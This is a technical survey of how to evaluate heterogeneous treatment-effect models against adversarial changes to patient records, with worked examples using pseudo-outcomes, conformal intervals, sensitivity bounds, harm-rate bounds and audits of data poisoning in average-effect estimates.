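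The method is still used on medical data. *Causal Machine Learning for Surgical Interventions* (2025) scores its model this way, on the stated assumption that a patient's nearest treated and untreated neighbours give a good estimate of the treatment effect. The paper attributes a high score to either poor matching or inaccurate predictions. This is reasonable, but it means that a high score alone is not evidence against the model.

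Altering a patient's record may change its nearest neighbour. A researcher can keep the original match, which gives a corrupted-instance test, or find a new one, which is closer to an error-region test. With a new match, the reference answer jumps whenever the nearest neighbour changes. An attack could then raise the measured error by moving the record next to someone who happened to do badly, even if the predicted effect stayed the same.

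### A number that is right on average

Instead of guessing the missing outcome, a researcher can rescale the observed one so that its average equals the effect. The simplest such pseudo-outcome is the transformed outcome:

$$Y^* = \frac{T\,Y}{e(x)} - \frac{(1-T)\,Y}{1 - e(x)}$$

Here $e(x)$ is the propensity score. If it is one half, $Y^*$ is $2Y$ for a treated patient and $-2Y$ for an untreated one. The factor of 2 makes up for having only half the patients on each side of the comparison. The table shows the result for the 60/40 group, along with a refinement called the doubly robust score.

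| Treatment | Outcome | Share of patients | Transformed outcome | Doubly robust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Recovers | 30% | 2 | 1 |
| Drug | Does not | 20% | 0 | −1 |
| No drug | Recovers | 20% | −2 | −1 |
| No drug | Does not | 30% | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | | | 0.2 | 0.2 |

No patient has a transformed outcome of 0.2, but the average is exactly right. This is enough to compare models. If a model predicts $p$ for everyone in the group, its mean squared error against the transformed outcome is

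$$E\left[(Y^* - p)^2\right] = 1.96 + (p - 0.2)^2$$

The 1.96 is the variance of $Y^*$, which is the same for every model, so the model closest to 0.2 gets the best score. A prediction of 0.2 scores 1.96 and a prediction of 0.7 scores 2.21.

The same calculation for a single patient is misleading. Suppose an alteration to a patient's record moves the prediction from 0.2 to 0.7. If the patient took the drug and recovered, the transformed outcome is 2 and the squared error falls from 3.24 to 1.69, so the alteration seems to have improved the prediction. If the patient recovered without the drug, the transformed outcome is −2 and the squared error rises from 4.84 to 7.29. The conditional average effect is 0.2 for both patients, and the difference is due to the coin flip that decided their treatment. Telling a prediction of 0.2 from one of 0.7 with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard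 errors) would take about 125 patients with this record, and telling 0.2 from 0.3 would take about 3,100.

Searching for the worst alteration for each patient adds a subtler error. Suppose a model correctly predicts 0.2, and small changes to the record can move its prediction anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3. The largest squared error against the conditional average is 0.01. But an attack that maximizes the error against each patient's transformed outcome would lower the prediction to 0.1 for patients with a value of 2 and raise it to 0.3 for everyone else. The mean squared error would be 2.186, 0.226 above the unavoidable 1.96. The model would look more than twenty times as fragile as it is, because the attack mostly exploits noise in the reference answer. If the researcher fixed the alterations without looking at the patients' outcomes, for example by raising every prediction to 0.3, the excess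 would be the correct 0.01.

### Doubly robust scores

The doubly robust score reduces the noise by starting from a prediction of both outcomes and using the observed outcome only to correct it:

$$Y^*_{DR} = \hat\mu_1(x) - \hat\mu_0(x) + \frac{T\,(Y - \hat\mu_1(x))}{\hat e(x)} - \frac{(1-T)\,(Y - \hat\mu_0(x))}{1 - \hat e(x)}$$

Here $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ are the estimated mean outcomes with and without treatment, and $\hat e$ is the estimated propensity score. With correct estimates in the 60/40 group, a treated patient who recovers gets $0.2 + 2(1 - 0.6) = 1$. The variance falls from 1.96 to 0.96.

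"Doubly robust" means that the average is right if either the outcome estimates or the propensity score is right. Suppose someone wrongly estimates both recovery rates at 50%. If the propensity score is correctly set at 0.5, the average is still 0.2. The average is also 0.2 if the recovery rates are right and the propensity score is wrongly set at 0.8. With both mistakes, the average is about 0.31.

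The scores in the table look like individual effects only because they all happen to be 1 or −1. A treated patient who does not recover gets −1 even if the drug made no difference to that patient. The scores would equal the individual effects only in the extreme case where the drug changes every patient's outcome, for better or worse.

Both kinds of pseudo-outcome become unstable when a propensity score is close to 0 or 1. If a patient had a 2% chance of getting the drug, got it and recovered, the transformed outcome is 50. Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, show that estimated scores can be this extreme even when the true probabilities are moderate. In their simulation, treatment depended on one hidden variable, and the two groups overlapped well. They then estimated the propensity score from many sparse features that stood in for that variable,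 as the words in a doctor's notes might. Many of the estimates moved towards 0 or 1, and the share below 0.03 or above 0.97 grew with the number of features.

Yu and Sun avoided this problem by using randomised trials, where the propensity score is known. Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, drew biased samples from the trials, trained effect models on the samples, and evaluated the models on the full trials. Their measure, $Q$, is the mean squared error minus a part that does not depend on the model:

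$$Q = E[\hat\tau(X)^2] - 2\,E[\tau(X)\,\hat\tau(X)]$$

The transformed outcome can replace the unknown $\tau(X)$ in the second term without changing its average. A model that always predicts zero has a $Q$ of zero, so any model with a positive $Q$ is worse than assuming the treatment does nothing. In the 60/40 group, a prediction of $p$ gives $p^2 - 0.4p$, which is −0.04 at $p = 0.2$ and 0.21 at $p = 0.7$.

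They tested 16 kinds of model on 43,200 samples from 12 datasets with real outcomes. In 62% of cases, the estimate had a larger error than predicting zero for everyone. Where at least one estimate was useful, 80% still had a larger error than predicting the same effect for everyone. These results seem a more serious warning than any disagreement between rankings, because they concern the size of the error and do not depend on invented outcomes. *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) also does not measure individual effects and instead compares candidate models by their relative error.

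A researcher could also train a second effect model and use its predictions as the reference. Curth and van der Schaar found that this favours models built in the same way as the second one, a problem they call congeniality bias. Pseudo-outcomes showed less of this bias in their experiments, but no criterion was best in all of them. *Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation* (2022), a larger comparison, also found no criterion that was best overall.

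Some medical researchers prefer to judge a model by the decisions it recommends. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) recommends choosing models by policy value, the average outcome patients would have if doctors followed the model's advice. The paper describes this as the closest available proxy for patients' welfare. Curth and van der Schaar left policy value out of their study, partly because an earlier comparison had found that choosing models by policy value worked poorly, even when the chosen models were judged by their policy value. Policy value also misses any change an attack makes to the predicted effect unless the recommendation changes too.

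### Allowing for the worst unseen outcomes

Huang and colleagues wanted a criterion that requires neither outcome predictions nor propensity weights. Their distributionally robust metric starts by expanding the squared error:

$$E\left[(\hat\tau - \tau)^2\right] = E[\hat\tau^2] + 2E[\hat\tau\,Y_0] - 2E[\hat\tau\,Y_1] + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every model. The term $E[\hat\tau\,Y_0]$ is an average over all patients, but the data contain $Y_0$ only for the untreated. For the treated, Huang and colleagues assume the worst. They consider every distribution of features and outcomes within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the untreated group's distribution, and take the largest average that any of them gives. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. This search over infinitely many distributions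 reduces to a minimisation over one number:

$$V_0 = \min_{\lambda > 0}\left\{\lambda\epsilon + \lambda \log E\left[e^{\hat\tau Y/\lambda} \mid T = 0\right]\right\}$$

A similar formula covers $Y_1$ for the untreated. Adding the pieces gives an upper limit on the PEHE, apart from the constant, and the metric selects the model with the lowest limit.

The radius $\epsilon$ has to be large enough to include the group whose outcomes are missing. If there is no hidden confounding, the distance between the treated and untreated groups depends only on their features, so it can be estimated from the data. Huang and colleagues recommend setting $\epsilon$ somewhat above this estimate to be safe.

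If the radius is too large, this caution favours models that underestimate effects, as the 60/40 group shows. With a radius of zero, the metric gives a prediction of $p$ the score $p^2 - 0.4p$, the same as $Q$, and the best prediction is 0.2. A radius of about 0.02 is enough to allow a recovery rate of 50% for both unseen groups, the treated without the drug and the untreated with it. The score then becomes $p^2 - 0.2p$, so the best prediction is 0.1, and the correct prediction of 0.2 scores no better than a prediction of zero.

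The metric mostly did very well in the experiments. When treatment depended moderately on the features, its average regret was 0.84, compared with 2.65 for a criterion that used a second effect model (a single network-free regression with the treatment as an input). The doubly robust score had a regret of 61, about the same as matching. When this dependence was stronger, the metric's regret rose to 15.5, mainly because it chose a very poor estimator once or twice in 100 datasets, while the second-model criterion's regret was 5.9. The metric was also worse at ranking all 36 estimators than at picking one near the top.

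The metric still did well when the researchers hid up to 90% of the features from the models, although the argument for the radius assumes no hidden confounding. The simulated effects were fairly simple, and in one setting the treatment had no effect at all, which suits a metric that favors small effects. The study therefore does not show how well the metric works when effects are large and complicated.

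"Robust" here refers to differences between the treated and untreated groups, not to small changes in one patient's record. A model could have the lowest worst-case error over whole groups and still change its prediction sharply when someone alters a single blood test result.

### The model's own earlier prediction

The last substitute needs no outcomes: the researcher compares the predicted effect on the altered record with the predicted effect on the original. Sun and colleagues build their training method on this comparison. Once their system has selected its features, a mask removes the rest from the record. Starting from this masked record, the search then takes repeated steps

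$$x^{(z+1)} = x^{(z)} + \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2} \odot m(x)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss between the new and the original predicted uplift, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $m(x)$ restricts the change to the selected features. Each step goes in the direction that increases the difference fastest. (If the original prediction also comes from the masked record, the difference is zero at the start and a squared loss has no gradient there. A small random first step would get around this.)

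The method then blends the altered record with the original in random proportions, so that the changes are not too extreme early in training. Training penalizes any difference between the model's predictions on the blended and original records. It also fits the model to the transformed outcome, which ties the predicted uplift to real data. Without the transformed outcome, the method's Qini coefficient on the video platform fell from 2.44 to 2.19.

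The noise experiment that motivated the method used much cruder changes than the search does, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and capping each change at 0.1. Sun and colleagues sorted the video platform's users into five groups by predicted uplift. With a good model, uplift should fall steadily from the first group to the last, but when they retrained an ordinary model on noisy data, the pattern changed a lot and sometimes reversed. They show three noisy copies for each model and do not report how far the search can move a trained model's predictions.

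On IHDP, the proposed method had a Qini coefficient of 0.90 (reported variation 0.10), compared with 0.84 for DragonNet. When users were split into ten groups, DragonNet had the higher rank correlation, 0.86 to 0.82. On the video platform, the method trailed on rank correlation with five groups but led with ten. These results all concern ranking, so they are not direct evidence that the method predicts effects more accurately.

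A changed prediction may also be correct. In the simulation by Papangelou and colleagues, the treatment works only in a subgroup, and patients leave it when one of their features reaches 0.545. If a member of the subgroup has a value of 0.54 and a true effect of 0.46, raising the value to 0.55 reduces the effect to zero. A perfect model's prediction would also drop by 0.46, and the prediction-change definition would count this as a successful attack. A model trained to ignore such changes would give similar predictions before and after the change, and would be wrong about at least one of them.

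Real effects seldom have such a sharp boundary, but even when the true effect varies gradually, a smaller change in the prediction is still legitimate. Deciding whether a particular change is excessive requires knowing how fast the true effect varies near that patient, which can't be determined from the model's own predictions.

Stability checks can also miss an error that is the same for everyone. Suppose a coupon changes the probability of a purchase by −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 for three types of customer, and a model predicts 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Every prediction is too high by 0.2. The error cancels when we subtract one prediction from another, so no search for changed predictions can find it. The Qini coefficient can't detect it either because, as Yu and Sun point out, it gives the same score to a model and to a copy that adds 1 to every prediction. But a shop that sent coupons to every customer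 with a positive predicted effect would include the first type, whom coupons make less likely to buy.

PEHE would reveal this error, with a value of 0.04. Sun and colleagues could have computed it for IHDP, where the outcomes are simulated, but they reported only ranking measures. A model can also be tested where the true effect is zero, and *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) includes behaviour under null effects among its diagnostics. A randomised experiment like the one on the video platform allows a simple check without simulation, because the average predicted effect should be close to the difference in average viewing time between the two groups. A large gap would show that the predictions are wrong on average, though errors in opposite directions for different users could cancel out and go undetected.

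## Can a prediction be judged against a range of possible effects?

Researchers can compare a prediction with a single number, either a matched patient's outcome or a pseudo-outcome, but an attack can exploit the error in that number. They can instead work out the range of effects that are possible given the data and stated assumptions, and call a prediction wrong only if it falls outside that range. Statisticians have built such ranges for the effect on one person, average effects and the share of people a treatment harms.

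### An interval for the missing outcome

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, start from conformal inference, a general way of turning a model's predictions into intervals with a known failure rate. Suppose a coin-flip trial tests a drug that lowers blood pressure, and we want a 90% interval for what a treated patient's pressure would have been without it. The method works as follows:

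1. Split the untreated patients at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. On the training set, fit a model that predicts a low and a high value of the untreated outcome for each record, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, $\hat q_{lo}(x)$ and $\hat q_{hi}(x)$.
3. Give each calibration patient the score $V_i = \max\{\hat q_{lo}(x_i) - Y_i,\; Y_i - \hat q_{hi}(x_i)\}$, which is positive if the observed outcome fell outside the predicted limits and negative if it fell inside.
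4. With 19 calibration patients, take the 18th smallest score and call it $\eta$.
5. Move both limits outwards by $\eta$ (or inwards, if it is negative).

If the model predicts limits of 120 and 140 for the treated patient's pressure without the drug, and $\eta$ is 6, the interval runs from 114 to 146. The patient's pressure with the drug was 110, so the drug's effect lies between −36 and −4. A predicted effect of −15 is inside this range, and +5 is outside it.

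The 90% figure holds because the new patient's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 20 scores, so it exceeds the 18th smallest of the other 19 at most 2 times in 20. This is true even if the model in step 2 is very poor, because a poor model produces large scores and therefore a wide interval.

Outside a randomised trial, untreated patients may differ from treated ones. Lei and Candès therefore weight each calibration patient by $e(x)/(1-e(x))$, where $e(x)$ is the propensity score, so that patients who resemble the treated group count for more. When the propensity score is estimated, the coverage is approximately right if either that estimate or the predicted percentiles are accurate. If everyone with a certain record gets the drug, the weight is infinite and so is the interval. This correctly shows that there are no comparable untreated patients, whereas nearest-neighbour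 matching would use the outcome of someone quite different.

A new patient has no observed outcome, so the outcomes with and without the drug both have to be predicted. The simplest method builds a 95% interval for each outcome and subtracts opposite ends to get the lowest and highest possible effects. If the intervals are 104 to 136 with the drug and 112 to 148 without it, the effect lies between −44 and +24, and we no longer know its sign. Lei and Candès also propose computing effect intervals for people in the study and training a second model to predict such intervals from a patient's record. One version gave much shorter intervals in their experiments and still reached the target coverage, but that coverage isn't guaranteed.

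### What the coverage promise means

The promise for an effect interval $C(X)$ is

$$P\big(Y_1 - Y_0 \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted rate of misses. The probability is an average over patients. If 80% of patients have a mild disease and their intervals always contain the true effect, the intervals for the other 20% can miss half the time and the overall rate is still 90%. Lei and Candès cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the rate for every kind of record and still give useful intervals. This matters for adversarial examples, because an attacker does not draw records at random and could move a patient's record to wherever the intervals are worst.

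The coverage guarantee also doesn't settle whether a prediction is wrong for a particular person. Among a thousand 90% intervals, about a hundred may miss the true effect, and nobody can find out which. Researchers can check only the rate. In a trial that assigns treatment by coin flip, the share of held-out untreated patients whose outcomes fall inside their intervals estimates the share of treated patients whose outcomes without treatment would have fallen inside theirs.

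Lei and Candès compared their conformal intervals with those of other methods on simulated data, aiming for 95% coverage of individual effects. Intervals from causal forests fell well short, as expected, since they are meant for the conditional average. A Bayesian method based on decision trees fell short when some patients' outcomes were much noisier than others'. The conformal intervals stayed close to 95% in that simulation whichever learning method supplied the percentiles.

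The method's drawback is that its intervals are wide. Lei and Candès applied it to data modelled on a national trial of a programme that tries to change students' beliefs about learning. They saw some evidence of positive individual effects only when they allowed more than 25% of intervals to miss the true effect, and no evidence of negative effects even when they allowed 50% to miss.

### An adversary who chooses the hidden confounding

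These intervals assume that there is no hidden confounding. Sensitivity analysis instead imagines an adversary who may introduce some, up to a limit, and asks how far the estimated effect could then be from the truth. Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors*, use a limit proposed by Paul Rosenbaum. Take two people with the same record $x$ but different values $u$ and $u'$ of a hidden factor. Their odds of treatment may differ by a factor of at most $\Gamma$:

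$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{P(T=1 \mid x,u)\,/\,P(T=0 \mid x,u)}{P(T=1 \mid x,u')\,/\,P(T=0 \mid x,u')} \le \Gamma$$

If $\Gamma = 1$, the hidden factor has no influence on who gets treated. If $\Gamma = 2$, one of the two might have a 2/3 chance of treatment and the other a 1/2 chance.

Suppose that half the patients with a certain record took a drug. Of those who took it 75% recovered, and of the others 50% did. The adversary cannot change these figures, but can choose how the untreated would have fared with the drug. Yadlowsky and colleagues show that the limit on the odds restricts this choice: starting from the treated patients' outcomes, the adversary may give the failures up to $\Gamma$ times as much weight as the recoveries. If the recovery rate among the treated is $p$, the lowest possible rate for the untreated, had they taken the drug, is

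$$\frac{p}{p + \Gamma(1-p)}$$

With $\Gamma = 2$, the worst-case recovery rate is $0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6$. Half the patients have a known rate of 75% and the other half have a worst-case rate of 60%, so at least 67.5% of all patients would recover with the drug. The same reasoning, using the best case, shows that at most 58.3% would recover without it. The effect is therefore at least 0.09, compared with the 0.25 we would estimate assuming no hidden confounding.

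| $\Gamma$ | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 4 | −0.06 | 0.49 |

A hidden factor would have to triple the odds of treatment before the drug might be useless on average. It may need to be even stronger because, although the bound on each recovery rate is the tightest possible, the two worst cases might not be able to occur together. Someone who knows how doctors chose the patients would have to judge whether tripling the odds is plausible. Yadlowsky and colleagues cite the classic example, the suggestion that a hormone might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. To explain it, the hormone would have had to make people nine times as likely to smoke.

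More data does not remove this uncertainty. In simulations with a true average effect of 1 and $\Gamma$ of about 2.7, the estimated range averaged 1.00 to 1.84 with 100 people and 0.99 to 1.77 with 1,600. In another simulation, an older method that matches similar people gave a wider range (0.87 to 2.13) than the newer method (1.00 to 1.78).

The ranges in the table are for averages. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) extends the idea to individuals by making conformal intervals wide enough for the least favourable hidden confounding. Its $\Gamma$ is defined slightly differently, because it compares a person's odds of treatment with the odds for everyone who has the same record. If half of those people get treated, a value of 2 allows individual chances from 1/3 to 2/3. The odds of two people can then differ by a factor of four, so a given value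 restricts the adversary less than in Rosenbaum's version.

Jin and colleagues report a $\Gamma$-value for each person, the smallest amount of hidden confounding at which the interval for that person's effect includes zero. In their study of students with and without a "mindset" programme, 20% of the students had $\Gamma$-values above 1.05 and 7.2% had values above 2, at the 90% level. This is stronger evidence than Lei and Candès found, probably in part because Jin and colleagues looked only for positive effects and could use one-sided intervals.

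Jin and colleagues' guarantee applies to a single student, not to the whole set of students selected. If the hidden confounding is no stronger than 2, a student without a positive effect has at most a 10% chance of a $\Gamma$-value above 2. But if none of a thousand students benefits, up to about a hundred could still have values above 2, and all of those apparent benefits would be false. They leave claims about such sets to a companion paper.

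### How many people does a treatment harm?

For yes-or-no outcomes, Kallus derived the tightest bounds on the share of people for whom a treatment turns a good outcome into a bad one. If $\mu_1(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$ are the recovery rates with and without treatment among people with record $x$, then

$$E\big[\max\{\mu_0(X) - \mu_1(X),\, 0\}\big] \;\le\; \text{share harmed} \;\le\; E\big[\min\{\mu_0(X),\, 1 - \mu_1(X)\}\big]$$

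If treatment reduces a group's recovery rate by ten percentage points, it must harm at least 10% of the group, which is the lower bound. Everyone harmed would recover without the treatment but not with it, so the share harmed cannot exceed the recovery rate without treatment or the non-recovery rate with it. The smaller of these two rates is the upper bound.

Recorded features can narrow the range a great deal. Suppose half of all patients would recover with a drug, and half would recover without it. The share harmed could then be anything from 0 to 50%, as with Kallus's two web pages. Now suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. In the first, 90% would recover with the drug and 10% without it. In the second, these rates are reversed. The drug harms at most 10% of the first group and between 80% and 90% of the second, so it harms 40% to 50% of patients overall. *Estimation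 of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* shows that the tightest bounds never require more than four groups. Patients are grouped only by which of these is most probable for them: recovery with treatment, failure with it, recovery without it or failure without it.

Kallus applied the bounds to an experiment on unemployed people in France, who received standard benefits, public job counselling or private job counselling. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly increase the rate of re-employment within six months. Calculated without the participants' recorded features, the bounds allowed for the possibility that the move would harm nobody. With the features included, the lower bound on the share harmed was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so the move must prevent some people from finding a job in that time.

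The lower bound can be positive only if the average effect is negative for some recorded group, so the evidence of harm comes from group averages. If a policy gives each group the option with the better average, its lower bound is always zero, and no amount of data on these outcomes could show that it harms anyone compared with giving every group its other option.

### Should bounds on harm decide who gets treated?

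Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, build harm into the treatment rule. They interpret "do no harm" as meaning that killing a patient who would have lived is worse than failing to save one who could have been saved. If each patient helped counts as 1 and each patient harmed as $-k$, the expected gain from treating people with record $x$ is

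$$\tau(x) - (k-1)\,h(x)$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the conditional average effect and $h(x)$ is the share harmed. The unknown share drops out only if $k = 1$.

*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn's attack on this approach, gives an example in which 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% recover without it. The average effect is 0.28, and the share of patients harmed is between 0 and 21%. If a harm counts twice as much as a benefit ($k = 2$), the gain from treatment is positive throughout that range. If it counts three times as much ($k = 3$), the gain lies between −0.14 and 0.28, so the data are not enough to decide whether to treat.

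Ben-Michael and colleagues then choose the rule with the smallest worst-case loss compared with some other policy, so the result depends on which policy they compare against. Treatment with $k = 3$ might lose 0.14 compared with never treating anyone, so their rule withholds it. But compared with a decision-maker who knows the share harmed, withholding treatment might lose 0.28 and giving it only 0.14, so the rule recommends treatment. When they applied the method to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, the recommendations also varied substantially with the weights and the comparison.

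Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, instead maximise recoveries subject to a cap on the share of patients harmed. If every patient were like those in Dawid and Senn's example and the cap were 5%, a rule that used the upper bound of 21% would treat nobody. Recoveries would fall from 49% to 21%, to prevent harm that may not exist. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the upper bound may be too cautious and suggest assuming that patients who would do well with treatment also tend to do well without it. In this example, that lowers the bound to about 11%, still above the cap.

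Dawid and Senn object to this loss of recoveries. One of Wu and colleagues' examples also weakens the case for harm bounds. Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis, reduced deaths in its trial but was linked to serious bleeding, and its maker eventually withdrew it. A trial can count bleeding directly as a separate outcome, so including it in the decision doesn't require a counterfactual.

Another objection concerns consistency. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three hypothetical options for latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

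| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (rank 1), 5/6 still have latent infection (rank 4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant disease (rank 2), 1/2 recover with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant disease (rank 3), 1/6 recover without side effects (rank 6) |

Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever the new one helps at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half of the patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half. The doctor therefore switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, but ends up worse off than at the start, because giving no treatment does better than giving weak antibiotics for at least two thirds of the patients. Comparing averages does not produce such a cycle. In this example, every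 option has the same average rank, 3.5.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the approach. They prove that it satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice if a person's preferences concern complete sets of potential outcomes and not only the outcome that occurs. They attribute circular rankings to methods whose rankings depend on which options are being compared, and give another method that never produces circular rankings.

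Koch and colleagues also reply to an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which counterfactual weights favour a 1/6 chance of death at Russian roulette over a 1/7 chance. They apply the same numbers to a judge deciding whether to require cash bail. Bail reduces the share of defendants who are arrested again from 1/6 to 1/7, but if a defendant's outcomes with and without bail are independent, about 12% of defendants are arrested again because of bail. A judge might reasonably care more about that harm than about the arrests that bail prevents.

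The reply rebuts the charge of incoherence, but a coherent preference may still depend on a number that no trial can determine. Koch and colleagues point out that data determine a utility's expected value only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome, and a rule that weights harm more heavily than benefit is not such a sum. I think the critics have the better case when judging whether a model made an error. In the 49% and 21% example, the treatment may harm nobody, so no value of $k$ would let us show that a recommendation to treat was wrong.

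### Altering the record inside a prediction band

None of these ranges allows for small changes to the input. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) allows for such changes in ordinary regression, where every training record comes with its outcome. The model predicts a band, which for a single feature $x$ contains every outcome $y$ with $|y - wx - b| \le \gamma$. Each real point $(x, y)$ has an adversarial region containing all the altered versions an attacker could produce. The model mispredicts the point if any part of the point's region falls outside the band, and the adversarial risk is the probability of drawing such a point.

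If an attacker can move the feature by up to $r$ without changing the outcome, this condition becomes

$$|y - wx - b| > \gamma - |w|\,r$$

so the attack in effect narrows the band. Suppose predicted blood pressure rises by 0.5 points per year of age, the band extends 16 points either side, and a recorded age may be wrong by 4 years. A patient's pressure then has to be within 14 points of the centre.

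This is a corrupted-instance test because the outcome stays fixed. The region can also include changes to the outcome. If real pressure also rises by 0.5 points per year, and the altered record describes an older patient, the region should move with the band, and the attack fails. This error-region version requires knowing how the true outcome responds to the change.

Campi and colleagues can estimate upper and lower limits on the adversarial risk from the training data alone, even for attacks stronger than those used in training. Applying this to treatment effects would require dealing with the missing outcome. In a randomised trial, a researcher could fit one band to the treated patients and another to the untreated. If each band has an adversarial risk of at most 5%, then for at least 90% of patients both outcomes stay inside their bands under every permitted alteration. Subtracting one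 band from the other gives a range for the effect, but the widths add, so two bands of ±16 points give a range of ±32 points. Yes-or-no outcomes would need a different theorem, because this one assumes outcomes vary continuously. Outside a trial, the treated patients no longer represent everyone, so the method would also need something like Lei and Candès's weights and an allowance for hidden confounding.

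### When is a recommendation certainly wrong?

Suppose the possible effects run from $L$ to $U$, and a patient should be treated if the effect is positive. A recommendation to treat is certainly wrong only if $U < 0$, and a recommendation not to treat is certainly wrong only if $L > 0$. If the range includes zero, we cannot tell from the data which recommendation is right.

In the group with recovery rates of 75% and 50%, a mistyped blood test could move one patient's predicted effect from 0.25 to −0.05, changing the recommendation to not giving the drug. With $\Gamma = 2$, every possible average effect for the group is positive, so the new recommendation is certainly wrong by that standard. With $\Gamma = 4$, the average effect could be −0.06, so the recommendation might be right. Whether a recommendation is certainly wrong therefore depends on the assumptions behind the range. Conformal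 intervals provide even less certainty, because some of them miss the true effect.

A prediction can be wrong and still lead to the right advice. If the alteration had moved the prediction to 0.6, it would be outside the range for $\Gamma = 2$, but the advice to treat would still be correct. If the alteration had moved it to 0.1, the predicted effect would have fallen by more than half but stayed within the range, so nobody could show that the new prediction was worse than the old one.

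A drawback of this rule is that it leaves many cases undecided. In Jin and colleagues' data, a recommendation against the programme would count as wrong for only 7.2% of students if hidden confounding could be as strong as 2. For a new patient in the earlier group with recovery rates of 60% and 40%, the individual effect could be −1, 0 or 1, so neither recommendation could be certainly wrong for that patient.

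An evaluation that uses ranges should report undecided cases separately, both before and after the attack. Counting them as correct would let a researcher make any model look robust by choosing a large enough $\Gamma$, and counting them as errors would penalize the model for gaps in the data.

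## What counts as an attack on an estimated average effect?

An average effect is estimated from a whole dataset, so an attack on it alters the dataset instead of one person's record. The attacker might add, change or hide records, which is known as data poisoning. The true average effect is still unknown, so researchers usually measure the attack by movement, meaning how far the estimate shifts from the one based on the original data. Like the prediction-change definition, movement requires no true answer, but it has the same weakness, since a large change may not make the estimate less accurate.

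*Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (Kim, 2026) addresses this for studies that pool records from several hospitals, registries or data vendors. Some of these sources might contribute selected records that pass routine checks. The audit calculates how far such records could move the estimated effect, but does not try to detect whether anyone has tampered with the data.

### What one record can do

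The audit applies to the augmented inverse-probability-weighted (AIPW) estimator, which averages everyone's doubly robust scores. To score a treated person, the estimator divides the error in their predicted outcome (observed minus predicted) by their propensity score and adds the result to their predicted effect. The same error therefore changes the score more when treatment was less likely.

Suppose a study has 100 people and an estimated effect of 0.5. Someone adds a treated person who had a 5% chance of treatment and a predicted effect of 0.5, and whose outcome is 2 below the model's prediction. The new person's score is $0.5 - 2/0.05 = -39.5$. The original scores add up to 50, so the new estimate is

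$$\frac{50 - 39.5}{101} \approx 0.10$$

One record has cut the estimated effect by four fifths, and a second one like it would bring the estimate to −0.28. If the new person's chance of treatment had been 50%, the score would have been −3.5 and the estimate would have fallen only to 0.46.

The large weight has a legitimate purpose. A treated person with a 5% chance of treatment stands in for about 20 people with similar records, nearly all of them untreated. If the new record came from honest sampling, it would be real evidence about those people and should receive the large weight. It is an attack if someone chose it for its score.

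This calculation leaves the fitted models unchanged, but an analyst who received new data would normally refit them. Suppose that 20 of the original 100 people have the same features as the new person, that only one of them was treated, and that the analyst's models are simple averages among people with identical features. The new record raises the estimated propensity score from 1/20 to 2/21, which roughly halves the weight. It also lowers the predicted outcome with treatment by 1, because that prediction is now an average over two people. The estimated effect in this group falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the overall estimate becomes $(80 \times 0.5 - 21 \times 0.5)/101 \approx 0.29$, so it moves about half as far as it did without refitting.

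### Finding the worst set of records

Kim's attacker knows the whole analysis and may add up to a fixed number of records, the append budget. The records must come from a catalogue that the analyst considers plausible. For the experiments, Kim built a catalogue with four versions of each person's record, which kept the person's features but combined treated or untreated status with an unusually high or low outcome. The attacker could add only one version of each person. An analyst can also limit how many records come from each contributor, each site and the whole network.

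If the models stay fixed, adding $k$ records to $n$ existing ones moves the estimate $\hat\psi$ by

$$\frac{1}{n+k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\varphi_j - \hat\psi\right)$$

Here $\varphi_j$ is the score of the $j$-th added record. Each record's contribution to the sum does not depend on which other records the attacker adds, so the attacker can sort the catalogue by contribution and work down the list, skipping any record that would exceed a limit. Kim proved that this greedy procedure finds the worst set of every size. The proof requires the limits to be nested, with each contributor belonging to one site, so it does not cover contributors who work at several sites. The strongest attack may also use less than the full budget, since another record helps only if its contribution is larger than the movement so far.

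That guarantee doesn't hold once the analyst refits the models. Kim therefore ranks records by their approximate total influence, which includes their effect on the refitted models, and reruns the analysis with the chosen records. When a single record was added, total influence predicted the change in the refitted estimate with about 30% less error than the record's direct contribution alone.

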